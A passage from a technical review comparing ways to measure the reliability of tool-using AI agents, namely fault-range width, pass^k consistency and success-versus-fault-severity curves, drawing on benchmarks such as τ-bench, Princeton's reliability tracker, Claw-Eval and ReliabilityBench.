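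Unlike ADR, this rule has no minimum success rate. An agent that fails every task has a gap of zero and would qualify for more noise, so a high noise level would guarantee less than a wide ADR range. The training did raise success on noisy airline tasks, where a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 46.0%, compared with 39.0% after the same kind of training without noise. That average doesn't separate the kinds of noise the model had trained on from new ones.

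Increasing faults gradually may also help, because an agent that faces frequent failures completes fewer attempts and has fewer successes to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that randomly disabling tools during training did little damage at low rates but clearly hurt performance when 10% of calls failed.

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained four models on more than 50,000 examples of recovery from tool failures, then tested them on errors missing from its catalogue of known failures. It reports recovery rates of at least 79%. However, the figures for individual models match those from the main test almost exactly, so we can't tell from them how much harder the new errors were. Recovery also depended partly on the catalogue itself. While running, the agent looks up the most similar failure there,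 and without this lookup one model's recovery rate fell from 89.7% to 61.4%.

None of these results compares performance at fault severities inside the training range with performance beyond it. An agent trained with failure rates up to 20% might do nearly as well at 30%, or its performance might collapse.

### Evidence from production

The studies in this section offer evidence that the injected faults are real. Zhou and colleagues matched each of their 22 disturbances to a problem report from a public software project or to a published study, though this doesn't show how often such faults occur. None of the studies tracked its agents in actual use, so they can't show whether a wider fault range means fewer failures for customers.

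Iannillo and colleagues counted fault reports, and in their mix 71.2% of faults are explicit errors, 19.1% are altered or wrong results, and 9.7% are delays or missing responses. They warn that these are shares of reported problems, not of failures in operation, and that people tend to report faults that persist and that others can reproduce. Quiet faults, such as a wrong fare, are probably underreported too, because someone has to notice them first. If so, real agents meet these faults, which they handle worst, more often than the mix suggests.

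An airline could fill part of this gap from its own records. Server logs usually contain error codes and response times, which would show how often calls fail, how long delays last and whether failures come in clusters. Finding stale or wrong answers takes more work, because someone has to compare a sample of tool results with the true fares. To learn whether injected-fault scores predict failures, the airline would then have to run several agents on similar bookings and check whether those with the best scores failed least.

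## Consistency over repeated trials

An airline whose booking agent serves thousands of customers needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. Fault ranges and average scores don't measure this, so testers run each task several times under the same conditions and compare the outcomes.

### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits code generation, where software can test every attempt and keep one that works. A customer whose refund went wrong gains nothing from knowing that a second attempt would have worked. For such jobs Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k") with τ-bench in 2024. It is the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. When k is 1, both measures equal average success.

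If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimates are

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, and k is 4. There are 70 groups of four runs, and 15 of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because two failures can't fill a group of four.

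A simpler method raises the success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power, which gives 0.32. This estimate is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

### The same average with different consistency

Two agents, A and B, could both complete 80% of their episodes in different ways. Agent A could have an 80% chance of success on every task, while Agent B could always complete the same 80% of tasks and always fail the rest.

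| | Average success | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.17 | over 0.99 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

ADR can't distinguish these agents because it compares only the average score at a bound with its thresholds. If faults lowered both averages equally, both agents would also get the same fault range.

The two agents are the extreme cases. For any agent with average success p, pass^k is lowest, at p^k, when every task is equally hard, and highest, at p, when the agent always completes some tasks and never completes the others. A fault range with a 50% threshold therefore guarantees very little consistency, since pass^4 could be as low as 0.06 at the edge of the range.

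Real agents are more reliable on some tasks than others, but they don't always pass or always fail a given task. GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight trials, was just under 25%. If it had been equally likely to complete every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o could evidently do some of the tasks almost every time, and many others only some of the time.

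The database and the customer's instructions were identical in every run. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words, to zero and left the simulated customer's at 1. Much of the variation therefore probably came from differences in the customer's phrasing, which the agent would also face in a real shop.

pass^k is still in use. *CAST* (2026), which presents a method for training tool-calling agents, reports it for τ-bench and for τ-trait, an extension that gives the simulated customers different personalities.

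### Princeton's measurements of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured consistency and tolerance of disturbances in the same agents. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The team excluded the other 24 airline tasks because another team had found errors in them.

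Their protocol calls for five runs of each task, with the temperature at zero where the model allows it. Further runs change one thing at a time:

- GPT-4o rewrites each instruction in five ways that imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words.
- Software injects faults into 20% of tool calls.
- Software changes the format of the data, for example by renaming fields or rewriting dates.

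For each change, the score is the share of its normal accuracy that the agent keeps, as described earlier.

They measure consistency differently from Yao and colleagues. If p̂ is the share of successful runs for a task, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would score 0.64 over many runs. With only five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 rather than 0, because chance makes the numbers of successes and failures uneven.

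According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page, the February 2026 preprint used a faulty version of this formula. It gave 0 to every task with both successes and failures, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. The final paper and the tracker use the corrected formula, so the preprint's consistency figures are not comparable with theirs.

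Three further measures concern how the agent works. One compares the kinds of action it takes from run to run, another compares their order, and the last compares resources such as cost and time. The tracker's scores for the 15 agents, which average the two sets of tasks, have these ranges:

| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of technical faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
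| Tolerance of changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Tolerance of paraphrased instructions | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Same outcome | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Similar use of resources | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Scores can be compared within a row but not directly across rows, since the first three rows are ratios of accuracy and the others come from separate formulas. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for technical faults, and eight scored 1.00. Scores for paraphrases and repeated runs varied much more between agents.

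Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures but do worse when a request is reworded. Paraphrasing had a stronger effect on GAIA than on τ-bench, and several models lost considerable accuracy there. In τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start the agent on a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake.

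Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and smaller ones often did as well or better. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. They also had each agent rate its confidence after each task. Recent models estimate their overall success rate more accurately than older ones did, but on GAIA they are no better at identifying which of their answers are wrong. An operator therefore can't rely on an inconsistent agent to flag its bad runs.

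### What the ceiling means for width

The eight agents with a perfect fault score range in accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and in outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.85. The agent with the highest overall robustness score of all 15, at 0.99, also has the lowest outcome consistency, at 0.55, so a buyer who chose by robustness would have picked the agent whose results varied most from run to run.

A fault range for these agents would depend heavily on the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 50% success, the agent with 16.7% accuracy would have no range, even though the injected faults didn't lower its accuracy. The width would then mostly reflect accuracy. If each agent had to keep 90% of its own fault-free score, for example, all eight would pass at this severity, and the tester would need harsher faults to distinguish them by width.

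This test was mild, and its conditions could be a lot harsher. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries work with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail about one time in ten, and only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. In a task with ten calls, the agent would see at least one fault about 19% of the time, compared with 89% without the retries.

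The faults were also mostly easy to recognize. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors made up 90% of the mix, and none of the faults was a plausible wrong value, which agents in Kraishan's experiment often missed. Iannillo and colleagues used mostly permanent faults and saw scores fall by 60%. Rabanser and colleagues note that their disturbances cover only part of what agents face. The near-perfect scores therefore show that current agents cope with rare, visible faults. A range that extended to long outages or stale data could still be informative.

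Paraphrasing is a more lasting problem for width because it has no natural scale. Rabanser and colleagues define four styles of rewording, from mild changes to the hurried typing they used for their main results, but these styles don't give ADR a quantity to increase in small steps. A list of fault ranges would therefore leave out paraphrasing, one of the disturbances that best separated these agents.

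### Newer models on the tracker

The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. The Princeton team reports that each new model is clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but that overall reliability has risen only slightly. Overall reliability is an average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors.

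Results for individual models show how much depends on the measure. The figures below come from two of the tracker's pages, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tolerance of technical faults | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tolerance of paraphrased instructions | 0.872 | 1.000 |

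Outcome consistency seems to have barely changed. We can roughly reconstruct pass^k from these numbers. The accuracies correspond to 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs, which suggests three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than the five in the paper's protocol. The consistency scores also fit three runs, and imply that GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five.

If so, GPT-5.2 completed 12 or 13 tasks every time and GPT-5.5 completed 18 or 19, so pass^3 rose from at most 0.50 to at least 0.69. Outcome consistency did not reflect this improvement because GPT-5.2 also failed seven or eight tasks every time, which count as perfectly consistent. An airline would care far more about the rise in pass^3 than about outcome consistency.

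Agents are less consistent on open-ended tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 a combined consistency score, covering outcomes, actions and resources, of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. The model's robustness scores were almost the same on both, at 0.97 and 0.95.

### Longer tasks

An agent's reliability also depends on how long the task is. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten models with publicly available weights on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, and ran each one three times with each model and each of two kinds of control software. With the standard software, average success was:

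| Time a person would need | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% |

Performance on short tasks was a poor guide to performance on longer ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks, 74.7% and 75.8%, but scored 54.5% and 34.3% on the longest.

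Khanal and colleagues define reliability as pass^k, but their results tables give only average success. The limits described earlier imply that GLM-4.5 Air's pass^3 was at least about 0.85 on the shortest tasks and at most 0.67 on the longest, so its consistency of success fell. The same comparison shows a fall for five of the other nine models, but for three of them the margin is about 3 percentage points or less, which chance could explain. For the remaining four, the possible values overlap, so the averages don't show whether consistency fell.

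The time a person needs is also an imperfect scale. Average partial credit for programming tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, but for document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more needed only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. The number of calls is probably a better measure of how many chances the agent has to go wrong.

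Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if each step failed independently, but the evidence for this is mixed. They treat a task in the 30-to-120-minute group as four times as long as a short one, so independent errors would reduce a short-task success rate of p to p⁴. Only two of the ten models did worse than predicted in this group. In the 5-to-30-minute group, where the prediction is p², six did worse, one of them very narrowly.

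Their explanation, that errors cluster because a confused agent stays confused, doesn't work for tasks where any error is fatal. If each of two steps fails 10% of the time independently, both succeed 81% of the time. If the failures always occur together, both steps succeed 90% of the time. Clustering raises the chance of a faultless run for the same reason that Agent B has a higher pass^4 than Agent A. Clustering could still lower the success rate on tasks where an agent would otherwise notice an error and recover.

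Khanal and colleagues also recommend splitting long tasks into short ones. They estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8%, its rate on the longest tasks, to 92.9%, its rate on the shortest. But the whole task succeeds only if every part does, so a task split into four parts, each with a 92.9% success rate, would succeed only about 74% of the time. Splitting helps if something checks each part and repeats the ones that fail. Allowing one independent retry per part would raise the success rate for the whole task to about 98%.

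### Where pass^k falls short

pass^k describes only the conditions in which the trials took place. The tools in τ-bench never fail, so an agent that retries after an error and one that gives up at once could have the same pass^8. Testers can repeat trials with faults injected, but then they need a separate set of runs for every kind and severity of fault.

Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of every task. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid $0.61 for each run of a retail task, including the simulated customer, so eight runs of all 115 tasks would have cost about $560. Testing at ten fault severities would have cost ten times as much. Small samples can make an agent look more dependable than it is. An agent with a 55% chance of success on a task still succeeds five times in a row about 5% of the time.

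High consistency can also mean consistent failure. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker completed 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, well above the median. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models became more consistent as GAIA's questions got harder, probably because they failed the hard ones every time. An agent that always solves a task correctly will also count as consistently failing if the test's answer key is wrong.

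pass^k gives no credit for consistent failure, but it also can't distinguish it from unpredictability when k is large. A task that an agent never completes contributes 0 to pass^8, and one that it completes half the time contributes 0.004. The difference matters to an operator, who can send the first kind of task to a human but can't tell in advance when the second kind will go wrong. Publishing the success rate for each task would solve this.

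### When to use width and when to use pass^k

Width is more useful than consistency over repeated trials when conditions are likely to change. The engineers who gave OpenAI's robot hand new fingertips needed to know how far its surroundings could change before the policy stopped working, and they would have learned little about that from more trials on the old hand. The same applies to an airline whose flight search fails more often in the holiday season by an unknown amount.

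pass^k is more useful when conditions are stable, the same jobs recur and each failure is expensive. An agent that issues refunds through a dependable payment system will rarely need a wide fault range. The airline would learn more from knowing whether its pass^4 is closer to 0.41 or 0.80.

Testers could also combine the two measures by changing how the fault-range protocol uses its 240 episodes at each bound. Instead of 240 separate draws, they could draw 60 combinations of task and conditions, run each four times, and widen the range only if pass^4 reaches the threshold. Agents A and B would then get different ranges. The estimate would be less precise, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points near 50%, compared with 3 for the average success rate, so testers would need about four times as many episodes to locate the bound equally well.

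## Curves of success against fault severity

To see how success changes as faults get worse, a tester can measure it at several severities and plot the results. For the booking agent, the tester might set the chance that a tool call fails to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and have the agent attempt the same tasks from the same starting database at each setting. Joining the success rates gives a severity curve. Four numbers summarize it:

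- The starting height is p(0), the success rate when the tools work.
- The slope is the success lost for each step in severity. It can be gentle in one part of the curve and steep in another.
- The area under the curve, divided by the length of the severity range, is the mean success over that range, with every severity counted equally.
- The crossing point is the severity at which success falls to a chosen threshold.

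### Range width as a crossing point

When ADR tests a single fault whose range starts at zero, it raises the upper bound as long as success there meets the threshold. The bound therefore stops close to the severity where p(s) equals the threshold, and the range width is approximately that severity. For a parameter that varies in both directions, such as friction, the width is the sum of the distances from the starting value to the points on either side where success equals the threshold.

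The match is approximate. Chance and the gap between ADR's two thresholds affect where the bound stops. ADR also varies the other parameters during the test, so it finds the crossing point of a curve averaged over those parameters.

A width measured at a single success threshold gives one point on the curve. If success never rises with severity, measuring the width at every threshold from 0 to 100% would reproduce the whole curve with its axes swapped. The average of those widths, each capped at the highest severity tested, equals the area under the curve.

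### Two agents with the same width

Two hypothetical agents, C and D, both fall to 40% success at severity 0.6. Agent C stays at 95% up to severity 0.5 and then drops in a straight line. Agent D declines in a straight line from 70%.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no faults | 95% | 70% |
| Success at severity 0.1 | 95% | 65% |
| Success at severity 0.5 | 95% | 45% |
| Width at a 40% threshold | 0.60 | 0.60 |
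| Width at a 50% threshold | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| pass^4 at severity 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Mean success from 0 to 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

At the 40% threshold, Agents C and D have identical widths and entropies, although Agent C performs much better at every severity below 0.6. Raising the threshold to 50% gives them different widths. A search that widens at 50% and narrows at 40% could stop anywhere from 0.58 to 0.60 for Agent C, but anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60 for Agent D.

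The pass^4 figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. If they aren't, Agent D's pass^4 could be as high as 0.65, which is still below Agent C's. But pass^4 at severity 0.1 doesn't show that Agent C's success rate falls 55 percentage points between 0.5 and 0.6. Mean success doesn't show the drop either, because an agent that completes 90% of its tasks at every severity has the same mean. If both lines continue past 0.6, Agent D overtakes Agent C, completing 37.5% of its tasks at 0.65 compared with Agent C's 12.5%.

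### Gradual declines and sudden drops

Retries can produce a curve like Agent C's. In the earlier example, a task has ten calls and software retries each failed call up to three times. If each attempt fails independently, the task succeeds 98% of the time at a failure probability of 0.2, 77% at 0.4 and 25% at 0.6. Without retries, it succeeds only 11% of the time at 0.2.

*AEROS* (2026), which describes control software for robots, reports success rates as the chance that any of the robot's skills fails rises from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, with 300 trials at each step. Its system, which can make a new plan up to ten times, stayed above 99% success up to a failure probability of 70%, then fell to 97% at 80% and 82.3% at 90%. At 90%, some trials used up all ten plans before finishing. Two published alternatives fell below 90% success at a failure probability of 50% and reached 27.7%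 at 90%.

Both shapes also appear when tasks get longer instead of tools getting worse. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine language models on four kinds of task. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step. In the other eight, it stayed high and then dropped. On a task that required the agent to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. The models are older and the tasks are synthetic, but the results show that a flat start doesn't reveal where a curve will fall.

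### ImageNet-C

Severity curves were in use before tool-using agents. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied the idea to networks that name the object in a photograph. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, takes test images from the large ImageNet collection and adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and noise, at five severities each. For each kind of corruption, they compute

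corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

where AlexNet is an older network that serves as a reference. The top line is roughly the area under a curve of errors. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others.

The area under the curve depends on both skill and robustness. ResNet-50, the newer network, misclassified 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%, a ratio of 0.55. On corrupted images, the average ratio was 0.77, so ResNet-50 was still better, but by a smaller relative margin. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second score, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before comparing them. By this score, robustness changed little from AlexNet to the ResNet family, or even declined slightly. The ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents has a similar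 purpose.

### Claw-Eval: repeated trials at four fault rates

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) combined a severity scale with repeated trials. The benchmark has 300 tasks. Its fault test used the 161 "general" ones, many of which involve simulated services such as email, calendars and customer records. Three models attempted each of these 161 tasks three times at fault rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

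The fault rate is the chance that a fault affects a given call to a service. Rate-limit errors made up 35% of the faults, server errors made up another 35%, and the remaining 30% were delays of two to four seconds followed by a normal answer. At the highest rate, 42% of calls returned an error and 18% were delayed.

The table gives the results at both ends of the scale. Most of the figures at 0.6 come from subtracting the reported losses from the fault-free results.

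| Model | pass@3, rate 0 | pass@3, rate 0.6 | pass^3, rate 0 | pass^3, rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 77.0% | 70.8% | 56.5% |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.9% | 75.2% | 57.1% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | not given | 55.9% | 31.7% |

Pass@3 hardly changed from the lowest fault rate to the highest, while pass^3 fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The gap between them widened with each increase in fault rate for every model. In additional models, pass@3 fell by an average of 3.1 points and pass^3 by 9.3 points.

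Faults mainly damage consistency and leave peak capability largely intact, as Ye and colleagues conclude, but average success fell too. With three trials per task, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an average between 74% and 77% without faults and between 63% and 70% at the highest fault rate. GLM 5 Turbo's average at the highest rate was between 55% and 65%. Neither model's average falls to 50% at any tested severity, so a 50% threshold on average success would give both a width of at least 0.6. With the same threshold on pass^3, only GLM 5 Turbo crosses it within the tested range.

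The scoring may exaggerate the drop. A run passes if it scores at least 0.75, and when it breaks no safety rule,

score = 0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery

Recovery is the share of tool types with an injected error that later returned a successful response. It counts as 1 if no errors occurred, so a fault-free run needs a completion score of at least 0.69 to pass, while a run that recovers from none of its errors needs 0.94. Some runs at high fault rates may therefore have failed with completion scores that would have passed at a fault rate of 0.

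The faults were also fairly easy to overcome, since each call's chance of failing was independent of earlier calls. Even at the highest rate, four attempts in a row would all return errors only about 3% of the time. Claw-Eval's curves measure tolerance of brief, visible faults and may be of little use for predicting tolerance of long outages or the mostly permanent faults that Iannillo and colleagues injected.

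An agent's settings can affect its success as much as faults do. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 fell by 24.2 points when the fault rate rose from 0 to 0.6. In a separate test without faults, Ye and colleagues reduced how much the model reasons before acting, and its pass^3 fell by 23.6 points, from 55.9% to 32.3%. Comparing two agents' curves therefore requires keeping such settings fixed.

All three models now have successors. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5.5, GLM 5.3 and two versions of Gemini 4. Ye and colleagues tested some intermediate releases without faults, but give no severity curves for them. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a pass^3 of 75.2%, 4.4 points above Opus 4.6, but its gap between pass@3 and pass^3 was wider, at 16.1 points compared with 10.0.

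### ReliabilityBench: a surface instead of a curve

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench*, from January 2026, extends the curve to three dimensions. Its reliability surface is

R(k, ε, λ) = pass^k at rewording level ε and fault level λ, averaged over tasks

Rewording ranges from small changes, such as synonyms and different date formats, to paraphrases that add irrelevant details and corrections. Gupta defines summaries of the surface similar to those of a curve: the volume under it, its slope in each direction, and a "critical threshold" where R drops below an acceptable level. This threshold is a crossing point, so a range width for faults would be one example of it.

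The experiment covered only a small part of this surface. It used 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reviews its failures. Each agent ran every task twice at each combination of three rewording levels (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and two fault levels (0 and 0.2), for 480 episodes per model. Another 320 episodes compared types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280.

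Rewording had the clearest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash's episode success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at the highest level tested. GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%, and it cost 82 times as much to run. With Gemini, ReAct fell from 97.5% to 90.0% and Reflexion from 96.3% to 86.3%.

The fault results are much less reliable. The reported losses from faults, 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion, are identical to the losses from rewording. Yet in the separate comparison of fault types, agents succeeded 96.25% of the time with a mixture of faults at the same level, barely below the fault-free rate. The evidence for Gupta's claim that rate limits are the most harmful fault is also weak. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 episodes with rate limits and 77 of 80 with the mixture, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

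Two fault levels are too few to locate a crossing point or to distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden drop. Two trials per task also give little information about consistency. Gupta acknowledges that higher values of k and more episodes would be needed. The surface is a useful way to organize measurements, but these measurements leave parts of it uncovered.

### From a curve to success in use

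The background section calculated success in use as a sum over a few severities. For a continuous scale, the sum becomes an integral:

success in use = ∫ p(s) w(s) ds

Here w(s) describes how common each fault severity s is among deployment episodes, and the area under it is 1. A severity curve gives p(s), but the operator has to supply w(s).

At an airline where fault severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, Agent C completes 95% of its bookings and Agent D completes 65%. Extending the straight lines to severity 0.7 gives 0% for Agent C and 35% for Agent D. If some episodes have severity 0.7 instead, Agent D becomes the better choice once they make up more than about 46% of the total.

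Range width gives the lower bound explained earlier, which replaces p(s) with the threshold inside the range and with zero outside it. For both agents, this bound is a 40% success rate at the first airline. Mean success over the curve equals the success rate in use only if every severity in the range is equally common, which is unlikely.

pass^k matters when an operator needs several successes in a row. Replacing p(s) with pass^k at severity s gives the chance that k attempts all succeed, provided they all take place at the same severity. Suppose an airline's tools work normally on half of all days and have severity 0.6 on the rest, and that all tasks are equally hard. Agent C completes four bookings out of four with a probability of about 0.42 if they fall on the same day, but only 0.21 if each falls on a random day. The operator therefore needs to know whether faults come in clusters as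 well as how common they are.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption in almost the same way, as average accuracy weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their benchmark's main score weights all severities and kinds of corruption equally. The drop in an agent's performance from benchmark to production depends on w(s), so no fixed figure for it can hold in general, including Gupta's suggestion that an agent with 90% on a benchmark will manage 70–80% in production.

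### Weaknesses of severity curves

The curve's shape depends partly on the severity scale researchers choose. A fault level of 0.2 means something different in each of three benchmarks. In Claw-Eval, 14% of calls return an error and another 6% are slow. In *ReliabilityBench*, faults affect 17.5% of calls, half with timeouts or rate limits and half with incomplete, outdated or reformatted data. In Rabanser and colleagues' benchmark, the software retries first, so at the 20% setting only about 2% of calls have a fault that reaches the agent. The same agent could therefore look robust in one test and fragile in another.

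Image benchmarks have the same problem despite their numbered levels. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering image models, used ImageNet-C and found that one kind of noise began to visibly hurt the model CLIP at level 3 and another at level 4. It left out level 5 because the corruption often hid the object completely. A drop at such a level reflects an impossible task more than a weak network.

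Some faults have no severity scale, so success can't be plotted against them. Ye and colleagues included several such faults in individual tasks. In one task, a help article recommended software that another article described as being replaced, and only 2 of 14 models passed all three trials. In another, a to-do list conflicted with a calendar, and no model passed any trial.

Success curves can also rise. In Mittal's chain task, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 20% of the time with two links, 53% with four and never with eight. This curve crosses a 50% threshold twice, and a search from the easy end would stop before finding either crossing. The percentages are consistent with about 15 trials per chain length, so luck may explain the rise. Llama 3.3 70B also improved on the longest tasks that Khanal and colleagues tested. Plotting the curve reveals such cases, which a single width would hide.

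Most curves vary one fault or one fixed mixture of faults. Separate curves for timeouts and stale data don't show what happens when both occur, and if a mixture lowers the success rate, its curve can't identify which fault was responsible. Testing combinations quickly increases the number of runs needed. Three kinds of fault at five severities each give 125 combinations, or 30,000 runs at 240 runs per combination.

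Even a simple curve multiplies the cost of a benchmark by the number of severities tested, so Ye and colleagues plotted only three models. Each model needed 1,932 runs. At the price of each model's fault-free runs, that comes to about $1,200 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $210 for GLM 5 Turbo. Detecting small losses takes even more runs, because agents' results vary even without faults. In Kraishan's experiment, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The effects of timeouts, changed formats and corrupted results were no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

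Testing fewer severities to save money can hide a sudden drop. Testing Agent C at Claw-Eval's four fault rates would give success rates of 95%, 95%, 95% and 40%. A straight line between the last two points gives 67.5% success at severity 0.5, where the true success rate is 95%. A tester who sees a large drop between two neighboring severities should test more severities between them.

### Comparing the three measures

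A measure is less useful if developers can raise it by training without making the agent more reliable in use. Width looks easiest to inflate, because an agent only has to stay just above the threshold at the edge of a range, and ADR trains it at that edge by design. Developers can raise pass^k by making an agent complete the same tasks every time, even if it completes no more bookings overall.

A severity curve is harder to inflate because success has to rise at many severities, but training on the same faults can still inflate it. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on ImageNet-C's corruptions for this reason and ask researchers to disclose it if they do. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur wasn't enough to handle others. Ye and colleagues keep a private set of tasks to limit such inflation.

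| | Range width | pass^k | Severity curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | How far one difficulty can grow before average success falls to a threshold | Whether an agent succeeds every time under fixed conditions | How far success falls as faults get worse, and whether it falls gradually or suddenly |
| Misses | How high success is inside the range, how fast it falls outside, and consistency | The effect of any change in conditions | Consistency, unless it plots pass^k; untested severities and combinations of faults |
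| Cost | About 1,200 runs per fault with a halving search; at least 7,200 to reach 0.6 in ADR's small steps | At least k runs of every task: 483 for Claw-Eval's general tasks with k = 3 | One full test per severity: 1,932 runs for Claw-Eval's four rates |
| How easily training inflates it | Easily, by training at the edges of the ranges or adding easy parameters | Fairly easily, by training on the test's tasks or making the agent repeat the same outcomes | Less easily, but training on the same faults raises it |
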